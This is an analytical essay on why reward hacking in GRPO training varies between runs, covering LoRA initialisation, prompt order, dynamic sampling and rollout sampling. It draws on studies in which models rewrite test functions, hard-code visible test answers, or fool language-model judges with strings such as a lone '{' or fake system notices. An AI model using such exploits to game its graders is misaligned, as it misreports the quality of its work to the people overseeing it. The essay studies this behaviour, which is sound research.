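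By default, B starts at zero and A starts at small random values. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that the original paper drew A from a normal distribution, while the official code and the widely used PEFT library use a uniform one. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) point out in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that one of the two matrices has to be non-zero, because if both started at zero, neither would ever receive a gradient.

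Because B is zero, BA is zero whatever A contains, so on the first step every run gives exactly the token probabilities of the pretrained model. If the sampling draws and the arithmetic are also the same, the first batch of rollouts is identical in every run, including any exploits it contains, and so are its rewards and advantages.

The runs separate at the first update. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W, and let s = α/r. The chain rule gives

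gradient for B = s G Aᵀ

gradient for A = s Bᵀ G = 0

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Only B moves. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, its new value is −ηs G Aᵀ, and the change to the weights is

ΔW = sBA = −ηs² G AᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηG. The extra factor AᵀA has rank r and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the rows of A, which are r random directions. (AᵀA is only approximately a scaled projection, because the rows are only nearly perpendicular.) With r = 16 and n = 4,096, these directions capture on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the gradient's squared length. Two runs with different A matrices will change their weights in almost perpendicular directions.

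The effects on the model's behaviour are much more alike than this suggests. For an input vector x that produced the gradient, the size of the change in the layer's output depends on the squared length of Ax. This squared length has the same expected value in every run, and if the entries of A are normally distributed, its relative standard deviation is √(2/r), or about 35% for r = 16. A language model also has adapters on many matrices, each with its own A, so these deviations partly cancel. Two runs should therefore learn roughly the same thing from the first batch, but with somewhat different strength and different side effects on other inputs.

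Most training jobs use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient, instead of plain gradient descent. Its first step moves every entry of B up or down by about the learning rate, so the formula above no longer holds exactly. Each row of the change to W is still a combination of the rows of A, because B acts only on the output of A.

From the second update on, B is no longer zero and A begins to change as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight language models on mathematics problems and measured how far the adapter's main directions turned during training. When B started at zero, the output-side directions, which B determines, generally turned more than the input-side directions, which A determines. At small learning rates, GRPO turned the output-side directions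 much faster than supervised fine-tuning did. These results suggest that the input directions from the initial draw partly survive the run, although Liu and colleagues didn't compare different draws of A.

Initialising an adapter differently changes where the randomness enters. If A starts at zero and B is random, the first weight change is −ηs² BBᵀG, which restricts the gradient on the output side instead. Hayou and colleagues found that the default works better on average, probably because it tolerates higher learning rates. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) recommends starting both matrices at non-zero values, which makes training less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low. With non-zero starts, the random draw changes the model before the first rollout unless the developer subtracts the initial product from W₀.

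Some methods calculate the starting matrices from the pretrained weights, so they need no random draw, but they may work poorly in reinforcement learning. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) reports that two such methods, PiSSA and MiLoRA, fail in reinforcement learning, while standard LoRA remains stable.

### How much the adapter's random start matters

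The random draw should matter most at rank 1, where the adapter begins with a single direction and √(2/r) is 141%. Zhao, Han and Hovy studied this case in *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026), using a model that writes image captions. Its early training depended heavily on one direction, the average difference between the model's representations of images and of text. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/64, so a random start is nearly perpendicular to the useful direction. A standard rank-1 adapter scored 98 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, compared with 138 at rank 8. A rank-1 adapter initialised along the useful direction scored 141, so the standard one was held back by its starting direction rather than its size. This was supervised training, and Zhao and colleagues expect ranks of 8 and above to be much less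 sensitive.

At higher ranks, the measured variation ranges from negligible to large. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) repeated training three times at each of several ranks from 4 to 256, varying the initial weights, batch order and other randomness together. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.14 points on one language task and one image task.

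*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. With one model, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, and a few did especially badly. With better learning rates, every LoRA run came within one point of full fine-tuning's median, so the low scores were due at least partly to a poor learning rate rather than to unlucky seeds.

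Adapters with similar scores can also differ in their individual answers. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found that adapters that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. That was enough to make more training data seem helpful under seed 42 at first, but the improvement disappeared in the average over three new seeds.

The largest spread comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught several models to reason in Greek. After trying several training sets and recipes, they retrained one configuration, with rank-32 adapters on a 35-billion-parameter model, changing only the seed. The seed set both the initial A matrices and the order of the training examples.

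| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The average score varied by 7.7 points across the three runs, more than any effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with so few runs its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7. Two runs were nearly identical and one was much worse, so the spread may reflect an occasional failure rather than consistent variation between runs. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the A matrices from that of the data order.

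The seed affected some behaviours far more than others. All three models reasoned in Greek essentially all the time, as nearly all their training examples had taught them to, but the share of answers that left out the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. An exploit is probably more like leaving out the line than reasoning in Greek, because the training data neither clearly teaches it nor rules it out. If reinforcement learning started from these three models, each could have a very different initial propensity for any exploit that involved the form of the answer. Most reward-hacking experiments, though, start every run from the same policy, so their runs would not differ in this way.

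In a reinforcement learning run, a random A matrix could plausibly decide whether the run finds an exploit, but mostly in the way that any small disturbance could. It can't put an exploit into the first batch, but it can make the first update raise the exploit's probability slightly more in one run than in another. For a common exploit, this should at most shift the onset, but for a rare one it could change whether the run ever samples it. At ordinary ranks, there is no reason to expect a particular A to favour hacking in general. These claims are inferred from the first-update formula and from supervised experiments. Testing them would take runs, like those of Deng and colleagues, that redraw the adapter's starting values while keeping prompt order and sampling draws fixed.

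## Prompt order and batch composition

Most training jobs shuffle their prompts, and the data seed determines the order. The main environment used by Deng and colleagues has 992 LeetCode programming problems. Each step uses 16, so one pass takes 62 steps. Runs with their larger model averaged 193 steps, or about three passes. Two shuffles therefore include the same problems about equally often, and differ only in which problems come early and which share a step.

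Problems early in the list also affect the model more, because the learning rate in these runs rises for ten steps and then falls along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero, it is at about 15% of its peak three quarters of the way through, so the same rollouts change the model much less late in training.

All 16 problems in a batch contribute to a single weight update, although they don't affect each other's advantages. Contributions from problems that reward the same habit add up, and contributions from problems that penalise it partly cancel them.

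Changing only the prompt order is hard. When the rollout engine draws from one random number generator, reshuffling pairs the same random numbers with different prompts, so the rollouts change too. The seed often controls other choices as well. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find elements on a computer screen, one seed determines which 8,000 prompts are selected from a larger set, their order, and the rollout sampling. Across three seeds, accuracy varied by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests.

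### Why order could matter for an exploit

Some prompts elicit an exploit more often than others. Before training, Deng and colleagues estimated the hacking rate on each problem and sorted the problems by that rate. If the hack-prone problems come first, the policy is first rewarded for hacking while the learning rate is high and before it has had much practice at honest solutions.

Prompts also differ in how often the model solves them honestly, which affects how strongly training reinforces an exploit. In a group of sixteen rollouts where one hacks successfully and the rest fail, the hack's advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, it is only about 0.9. The hack therefore gets over four times the weight when the model can't solve the problem honestly.

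Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) varied this competition. The company trained a model with one billion parameters to write short texts under rules such as "no commas", and added a hidden reward for using the word "silver". Half of the texts contained "silver" by step 38 when a text had to meet every rule at once to earn the honest reward, which stayed near zero. This took 47 or 51 steps when the honest task was so easy that its reward was at the maximum from the start, and 58 or 77 steps when the honest reward could still improve gradually. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting and no spread, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

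*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found a similar effect on LeetCode problems, with a loophole that also lets the model write its own test function. For roughly the first ten steps, the paper's two models often rewrote the tests but kept real checks, which their faulty solutions then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly attempted honest solutions. They then returned to rewriting the tests, now with functions that only printed a message, and hacking became the main behavior.

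Replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones kept only one of the two models from returning to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the retreat became shorter and successful hacking began sooner. Drawing many solvable problems by chance during the retreat could therefore plausibly delay hacking. Still, the three phases appeared under all five seeds for both models, so ordinary variation between runs didn't prevent the hack.

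For the same reason, a model can learn a weak shortcut early in training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), an answer earned up to 0.1 points for its format and up to 0.9 for being correct. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters often learned to earn the format points first, while a 7-billion-parameter model didn't, probably because it already solved enough of the problems.

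### How an exploit spreads from prompt to prompt

Order matters more if a hack on one prompt makes hacks on other prompts more likely. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in a model small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and answered each of 64 multiplication problems with one of 100 two-digit strings. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer while keeping the grader's overall error rate constant.

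For very small training steps, the log-probability of a wrong answer h on problem x changes at the rate

d/dt log π(h | x) = average over problems x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, h), (x′, y′)) ]

Here r is the reward for answer y′ on problem x′. K measures how much an update that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes h more likely on x. The covariance is taken over the policy's possible answers to x′. If each problem had its own weights, K would be zero between different problems, and no problem could influence another. With shared weights and positive K, training on a problem makes h more likely on every problem if h is rewarded there, and less likely if it isn't. A problem has more influence if the model is already likely to answer it with h.

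The experiment showed both effects. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted probability was on wrong answers. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 16% when all 64 problems shared one. The difference was much larger with sampled GRPO, which produced a fall of 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and a rise of 66 with a shared one. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the network, the share of hacks no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

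In a real training job, the average covers only the problems in the current batch. A judge that accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems, like the one in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, would accept it on an average of about ten problems in a batch of 16. Chance could easily make that seven or thirteen, so the push on "{" would vary from batch to batch. In Deng and colleagues' environment, a rigged test function works on every problem, so batches differ mainly in how often the model tries the hack and how many honest solutions compete with it.

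The small model's runs also show that divergence isn't necessarily caused by prompt order. In the 16% condition, the ten runs ended with hack shares from 2% to 56%. Li, Pandey and Chen calculated each update exactly, from all problems and all possible answers, so neither prompt order nor rollout sampling could have caused the spread. Each seed had its own starting model, and this difference was enough to cause it.

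How far an exploit spreads in a full-sized language model seems to depend on the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a number puzzle whose checker they could override, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on those problems rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it, although the models switched from overriding the checker to hard-coding the visible test cases. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, reports that it was difficult to get Qwen 3 models to hack across about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In its supervised fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalised hacking much more readily. A single exploit that works on every problem probably spreads more easily than a general tendency to look for a different exploit on each one.

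### The SimHack experiments

Deng and colleagues' data come closest to a direct test of prompt order. They cover 325 GRPO runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Together, the runs included more than 75,000 training steps and 19.3 million rollouts, and used about 9,000 GPU hours.

Most of the runs (305) used the "overwrite" loophole, in which the model can supply its own test function. The other 20 used a "lazy" loophole, in which the prompt asks for the most minimal code that passes the examples shown. A solution that passes only those examples earns full reward. Deng and colleagues count a solution as a hack if it passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests. This excludes honest but incomplete solutions, which usually pass some hidden tests.

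The main comparison consisted of ten training runs of the 4B model under each of eight recipes, all with the overwrite loophole. Two recipes differed only in the random order of the prompts. Three others sorted the prompts by the starting model's behaviour: most hack-prone first, most hack-prone last, or easiest first. The remaining three used another random order, with either a lower learning rate or more rollouts per prompt.

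Deng and colleagues then built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset of hacking without training the model. For each problem it stores three probabilities, for a correct response, a hack and anything else. One simulated step has three parts:

1. The simulator takes the next problems from the recipe's list.
2. For each problem, it draws as many outcomes as the recipe has rollouts, according to the stored probabilities.
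3. It calculates advantages as GRPO does and uses them to change the stored probabilities of all problems, including those outside the batch.

The third part works on log-odds, with "anything else" as the reference. Let Δ be the change in these log-odds since the start of training. The update is

g = A ⊙ Δ + b

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)g

Δ ← Δ + ρM

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The term b is the new push from the current batch, and A strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. M is a running average that smooths the updates, β₁ sets how slowly it changes, and ρ follows the learning rate.

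To calculate A and b, the simulator gives every combination of problem and behaviour a few "sender" numbers and a few "receiver" numbers. It averages the senders in the batch, weighted by their advantages, and multiplies the result by each problem's receivers. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore raise the odds of hacking on another, without a separate coefficient for every pair.

The researchers fitted these numbers to ten runs of the 0.6B model under a single random order. To predict a 4B recipe, they sampled the untrained 4B model to get its starting probabilities and ran 100 simulations. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The simulator ranked the recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 is a perfect ranking).

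As a comparison, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each recipe's ten real runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. This did worse than the simulator, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, partly because the median of five runs is a noisy predictor of the median of five others. Even a perfect prediction of the ten-run median would have had roughly half that error, so the simulator's remaining error is about what chance variation between repeats would produce.

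### Two random orders

The split-half errors also show how much onset varies when the order stays the same:

| Recipe | Average gap between the two halves' median onsets | Simulator's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 17% | 13% |
| Random order 2 | 28% | 14% |
| Hack-prone first | 27% | 8% |
| Hack-prone last | 45% | 18% |
| Easiest first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 40% | 19% |
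| 64 rollouts per prompt | 22% | 8% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row probably mean that most or all of those runs never reached the threshold, so their onset was recorded as the last step.

If onset steps are normally distributed, a 17% gap between medians of five runs implies a standard deviation of about 28% for single runs, and a 28% gap implies about 46%. With a typical onset at step 100, repeats of the same order would often differ by 30 steps or more. The repeats share one order, so this spread comes from rollout sampling, GPU arithmetic, program time limits and perhaps the LoRA adapter's initial weights, if they were redrawn for each repeat.

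With this much variation between runs, ten runs of each of the two random orders could reveal a difference in median onset only if it were at least about 40%. Two orders are also too few to estimate reliably how much random orders vary in general, because a standard deviation estimated from two values has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. The experiment therefore shows that onset varies a lot even when the order stays the same, but it can't rule out a reshuffling effect of similar size.

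Prompt order may affect how much the other sources of randomness matter. In the table, repeated runs agreed most when easy problems came first and least when hack-prone problems came last. Putting hack-prone problems last may keep the exploit rare for longer, so the outcome depends more on chance in sampling. With ten runs per recipe, this evidence is only suggestive.

### Deliberate curricula and ordinary shuffles

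Deliberately sorting the prompts has a much clearer effect. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained the 4B model on them. The median onset of hacking under these orders came on average 96.6% later than under four ordinary curricula (random order, hack-prone prompts first, hack-prone prompts last, and easiest prompts first). Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79. The four orders were picked before the real runs, so the delay isn't just the result of picking lucky runs.

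The model also produced more honest solutions under the selected orders, by 4.7% in relative terms. The researchers measured this just before onset, so part of the gain may come from the longer training that a later onset allows.

Putting easy problems first led to relatively early hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest solutions are left to compete with the exploit. That fits the results of Wu and Tang and those of Prime Intellect.

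These curricula show how much order can affect a run, but a random shuffle almost never produces anything like them, because it nearly always spreads the hack-prone problems fairly evenly. Suppose 99 of the 992 problems are hack-prone. An order that puts them first uses them all within seven steps. A random shuffle places about 16 of them in the first ten steps, and between about 9 and 23 in 95% of shuffles.

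An ordinary reshuffle could matter much more if only a few problems trigger the exploit. With three such problems, all of them fall in the second half of the first pass in one shuffle out of eight. The order could determine whether the exploit appears at all in a short run, but in a run with several passes it would more likely change when the exploit appears.

SimHack suggests that some problems have more influence than others. Deng and colleagues ranked the problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one raises hacking on the others. Rollouts from the top three included a program that returned hard-coded answers for the example inputs and 0 for everything else. With the lazy loophole, such hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate. However, the ranking comes from fitted coefficients, so it is a prediction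 of each problem's influence rather than a measurement.

When there is no reward hacking, reshuffling the prompts usually changes the average score little. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with three seeds that controlled both data order and rollout sampling, and its baseline method had a standard deviation of 0.32 points over 14 tests. The runs of *LODESTAR* with different seeds also scored much alike, though they grouped and ordered the same 1,939 questions differently.

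The timing of a training collapse can be insensitive to data order. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on very old rollouts until its reward suddenly dropped. At every learning rate that led to a collapse, three seeds with different data orders and rollouts collapsed in the same rollout batch. Each batch supplied 32 updates, so smaller differences in timing would not show. The steady effect of stale data was apparently much stronger than the effect of the random differences.

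In other runs, small differences can lead to very different results. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), plain GRPO on a number puzzle ended at 7.7% accuracy under two of four seeds and at 43–47% under the other two. Two curricula that controlled problem difficulty avoided such low scores under all four seeds. This is encouraging for curricula, but with only four runs per method, the difference could easily be due to chance. *ReOrder-OPD* (2026) cites comparisons in which neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order was consistently better.

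### When earlier rollouts choose the prompts

Dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced in a popular variant of GRPO, makes the prompts in each batch depend on the model's behaviour. The trainer discards every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, because the advantages in such a group are zero, and samples new prompts until the batch is full.

When training discards some groups, the data seed still fixes the order of the prompts, but not which of them reach the update. If one different token turns a failing program into a passing one, one run may discard a group that the other keeps in its batch. One run may then need an extra round of prompts, which leaves the two runs at different places in the prompt list for the rest of training.

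Filtering often leaves too few prompts to fill a batch, so the system has to sample another round. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small model on school mathematics with batches of 32 prompts, selected from rounds of 96. When the filter used correctness, 29 of 40 steps needed a second round, for a total of 69 rounds. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating three to nine times as many samples for each batch, and discarding many useful ones because the batch was already full. Some systems don't replace the discarded groups, so the batch size varies. In two runs described in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), the filter kept 432 of 1,152 responses in one run and 240 of 1,152 in the other at the last logged step.

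Yu also shows that the filter's rule can matter far more than the data seed. The reward subtracted a penalty for length, so the shortest wrong answers scored better than longer ones. Without a filter, the model learned to give up quickly. Its accuracy fell from about 71.5% to 24.7%, 0% and 2.2% in three runs with the same seed. A fourth run, with a different data order and different sampling draws, fell to 1.4%, which is within the range of the other three. When the filter set advantages to zero for prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, accuracy stayed near 75% in all four runs.

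A filter based on the penalised score doesn't have this effect, because wrong answers of different lengths get different scores, so their groups stay in the batch. In a comparison on the same trainer, the run with this filter never needed a second round of prompts and ended at 16% accuracy, while the run with the correctness filter ended at 76.3%.

Dynamic sampling could also amplify a rare exploit if the filter uses the same flawed grader as the reward. When the model can't solve a problem, the trainer normally discards the whole group. If one rollout hacks the grader successfully, the group has mixed rewards and the trainer keeps it. The trainer also replaces other failed groups with rollouts on new prompts, and some of those may contain hacks too. Once every rollout for a problem hacks the grader, the filter discards that group again. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling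 concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. With a working exploit, these include problems that the model only sometimes hacks.

Adaptive curricula use past rewards to choose the next prompts. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and estimates how much the rewards in each bin currently vary. For each place in the batch, it randomly samples a value from its estimate for each bin and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest value. Rewards vary widely in a bin where some rollouts hack and others fail, so this method would tend to return to that bin. Two runs would then train on different prompts soon after their rewards first differed, even with the same data seed.

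## Rollout sampling: drawing an exploit and reinforcing it

After the trainer chooses the prompts, the rollout engine generates responses by randomly sampling each token. The policy learns an exploit in two phases. In the search phase, the engine has to sample the exploit at least once and the grader has to accept it. In the reinforcement phase, the updates have to make the exploit more likely until it dominates. A run can stay free of hacking because either phase failed, and chance affects each phase differently.

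### The search phase

Suppose the engine writes N rollouts per step. If the exploit's propensity is p and the grader accepts it with probability a, its exposure is Npa. Over T steps the engine writes NT rollouts, so the chance of at least one rewarded exploit is

1 − (1 − pa)^(NT) ≈ 1 − exp(−NpaT)

as long as p stays constant. With 256 rollouts per step, 200 steps and a grader that always accepts the exploit, this gives:

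| Propensity | Exposure per step | Expected draws in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.23 | 46 | Practically 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.000026 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

At a propensity of 0.0009, the engine draws the exploit about every four steps, so every run finds it. At 0.0000001, about one run in 200 does. Between these propensities, runs with the same settings often differ in whether they find it. A run's chance of finding the exploit is between 5% and 95% for propensities from about 0.000001 to 0.00006.

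The formula works even if very few prompts elicit the exploit. Suppose only one prompt in 992 elicits it, and does so in 1% of its rollouts. The average propensity is then about 0.00001. In 200 steps of 16 prompts, the run reaches that prompt about three times and draws 16 rollouts each time, so the chance of drawing the exploit at least once is again just under 40%.

Assuming a constant p is less safe, because training on other responses also changes p. Lyu and colleagues found that the strings they planted in their model tended to become rarer during training unless the judge accepted them. If an exploit becomes rarer in this way, most of its chances to be sampled come early in the run.

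Researchers can estimate the propensity p before training, but they need many samples to recognise when chance will decide whether a run finds the exploit. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples for each starting policy and set of problems. If an exploit appears in none of them, its propensity is below 0.00075 with 95% confidence, which rules out the first row of the table but not the other two. At a propensity of 0.00001, researchers would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

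### How sampling settings change the odds

The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens are sampled. The engine divides the model's raw score for each possible token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose an exploit depends on a token with a probability of 0.1%, and only one other token is possible. A temperature of 0.7 lowers that probability to about 0.005%, and a temperature of 1.2 raises it to about 0.3%. If the exploit needs several unlikely tokens, the changes in probability multiply.

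Once an exploit is the model's usual response, temperature has the opposite effect, and raising it makes the exploit less frequent. One of the trained models in *Countdown-Code* hacked in 85.0% of responses at temperature 1 and in 96.3% at temperature 0, where the engine always takes the most probable token.

Top-p truncation can rule out an exploit. With a threshold of 0.95, the engine keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, and never draws the others. If every route to the exploit passes through an excluded token, the propensity is exactly zero and more rollouts won't help. Lyu and colleagues trained at temperature 1 without truncation, so every token stayed possible. Two of their judges sampled verdicts at temperature 0.6 with a threshold of 0.95, so whether a particular response was accepted was partly random too.

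Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64, with the same number of prompts, quadruples N and therefore the exposure. If the trainer instead cuts the number of prompts to keep the batch at 256, the exposure stays the same, but the exploits are spread across fewer groups. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) calculates the chance that a group contains at least one success, which for G rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^G, or about Gp when successes are rare. The paper is about models that have to recover from deliberately corrupted reasoning, but the same arithmetic applies to exploits.

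More rollouts don't speed up learning in proportion. Trainers usually average the update over the batch, so four times as many exploits each count a quarter as much. However, the advantage of a lone success grows roughly with the square root of the group size. This may be why Deng and colleagues saw hacking start earlier with more rollouts per prompt, although they also found that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine when it starts.

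### What one success is worth

Suppose accepted responses earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, and let q be the share of the group that the grader accepts. The mean reward is q and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the advantage of an accepted response is

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

For a lone success in a group of eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is √7, or about 2.65. Many trainers divide by G − 1 instead of G when they estimate the standard deviation, which multiplies the result by √(7/8) and gives 2.47. Lyu and colleagues' formula uses this version, and so does the following table:

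| Accepted responses out of eight | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

On easy problems, an exploit therefore gains little when the grader accepts it and loses a lot when the grader doesn't. If the grader accepts the exploit with probability a, the average advantage of a rollout that tries it is roughly

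(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This is positive only if the grader accepts the exploit more often than the group's responses in general. For a string that fools the grader 60% of the time, it is well above zero where the grader accepts 20% of responses and negative where the grader accepts 65%.

### How many successes it takes

If the policy needs k rewarded exploits before hacking takes off, and they arrive at a constant rate, the expected wait is k divided by the exposure, and the standard deviation is 1/√k of the expected wait. When k is 1, the standard deviation equals the expected wait, so one run may easily take several times as long as another. It falls to 20% of the expected wait when k is 25 and 5% when k is 400, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over hundreds of rewards.

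The rate rises, though, because each reward makes the next one more likely. As a simple model, suppose every reward raises p by 10%. A hundredfold rise then takes about 48 rewards, and the first seven take up about half of the expected time. Luck in those few draws affects the timing far more than later luck, so the relative spread is 22%, compared with 14% for 48 rewards at a constant rate. If each reward raises p by a fraction c, the relative spread for a large rise is about √(c/2).

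In this model, doubling the initial exposure halves every wait, so the time to onset is inversely proportional to the initial exposure even though the exposure keeps changing.

In this model, a run can also draw an exploit without learning it. In the 40% case, the first reward raises p only from 0.00001 to 0.000011, and the next draw takes another 350 steps on average. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on the chance of learning the exploit. The first draw could determine whether the run learns the exploit only if a single update made the exploit many times more likely.

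Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this self-reinforcement without any sampling luck. They described training as gradient flow, in which the policy follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps. Let A be the probability that the grader accepts a response, and h the share of hacks among accepted responses. The log-odds of h then change at the rate

A(1 − A) × [ L + h‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

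Here s_H and s_G are the average directions in which moving the weights makes hacks and correct responses, respectively, more likely. The last term is never negative, and with those directions fixed it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking reinforces itself. The term L, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, measures whether moving from rejected towards correct responses also favours hacks over correct responses. When hacks are rare, h is close to zero and the sign of L, which can be positive or negative, determines whether the share of hacks rises or falls.

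In a small simulated problem, the trend in correct responses depended on the share of accepted responses that were hacks at the start. When that share was 10%, correct responses became more common throughout the training the researchers observed. At 30%, they became more common at first and then less common, and at 50% they declined from the beginning. A real run that drifted from 10% to 30% through chance in sampling could therefore develop differently, though this is an inference from the simulation.

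Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model with ordinary GRPO. The task was to produce a 12-digit answer, but the grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two. After fine-tuning on a mixture of examples, the model hacked in 39% of its responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 rollouts each, the average over five seeds was 97% hacks and 2% correct answers, and correctness had fallen in every run. At the initial hack rate, the first batch would contain about six hacks on average, so chance had almost no effect on whether a run found the exploit.

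### The experiments of Lyu, Zhao and Qin

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy learns. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems for 300 steps of 256 rollouts each, with a language model judge's verdict as the only reward. They looked for 14 families of responses that fool the judge, such as a lone "{", a bare claim that the answer is correct, or a fake system notice.

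Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 families, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all 19. Over 300 steps, that is still about eight rewarded responses. A run would therefore almost certainly get through the search phase, but it would receive far too few rewards to learn from them.

To make the exploits learnable, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with one string from each family. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across the three seeds so that every string had each percentage once. Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often each fine-tuned policy produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted each string on 471 problems.

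The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 core runs, which combined four judges, a hard and an easy set of problems, and three seeds;
- 9 runs on the hard problems with three further judges;
- 3 control runs on the hard problems without planted strings.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in six runs, and the one the policy produced most often in two. In five runs, it led on neither measure but had the best combination of the two. No pattern with an initial exposure below 1.92 took hold in any run.

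A more accurate judge can also be more exposed to an exploit. One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On the hard problems, policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge under all three seeds. They learned to exploit the original under only one, which was also the only seed whose doses pushed the original judge's highest exposure above 1.92.

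The planned change of doses explains the original judge's single failure well, but someone who assumed the three seeds were pure repeats might attribute it to luck.

None of the three control runs learned an exploit. Three clean runs alone can't rule out a hacking chance as high as 63%, but luck is an unlikely explanation because exposure was very low.

### How much of the timing was luck

Each winning pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset. Onset time was almost exactly inversely proportional to initial exposure (log-log slope −1.03), although by then the winners had been collecting rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. The simple growth model above predicts the same relationship.

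With that many rewards, luck in the draws should move the onset by only about 4 to 7%. The observed scatter around the trend was much larger, with onset in typical runs falling between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the predicted step, so most of it must have other causes. The researchers tested the policy only every ten steps, and the strings and judges differed in ways that exposure doesn't capture, such as the size of the advantage.

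Six further runs come closer to being repeats. In each, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. They ran each pair with two seeds at the same doses, although the seed still changed the other fine-tuning examples and their order.

| Planted patterns (share of examples) | Seed | First exploit | Onset | Onset of the other pattern |
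|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (2.0%), claim of proof (1.0%) | 0 | Claim of authority | 60 | None |
| Same | 1 | Claim of authority | 50 | 70 |
| "{" (2.0%), "Thought process:" (1.0%) | 0 | "{" | 40 | 50 |
| Same | 1 | "{" | 40 | 170 |
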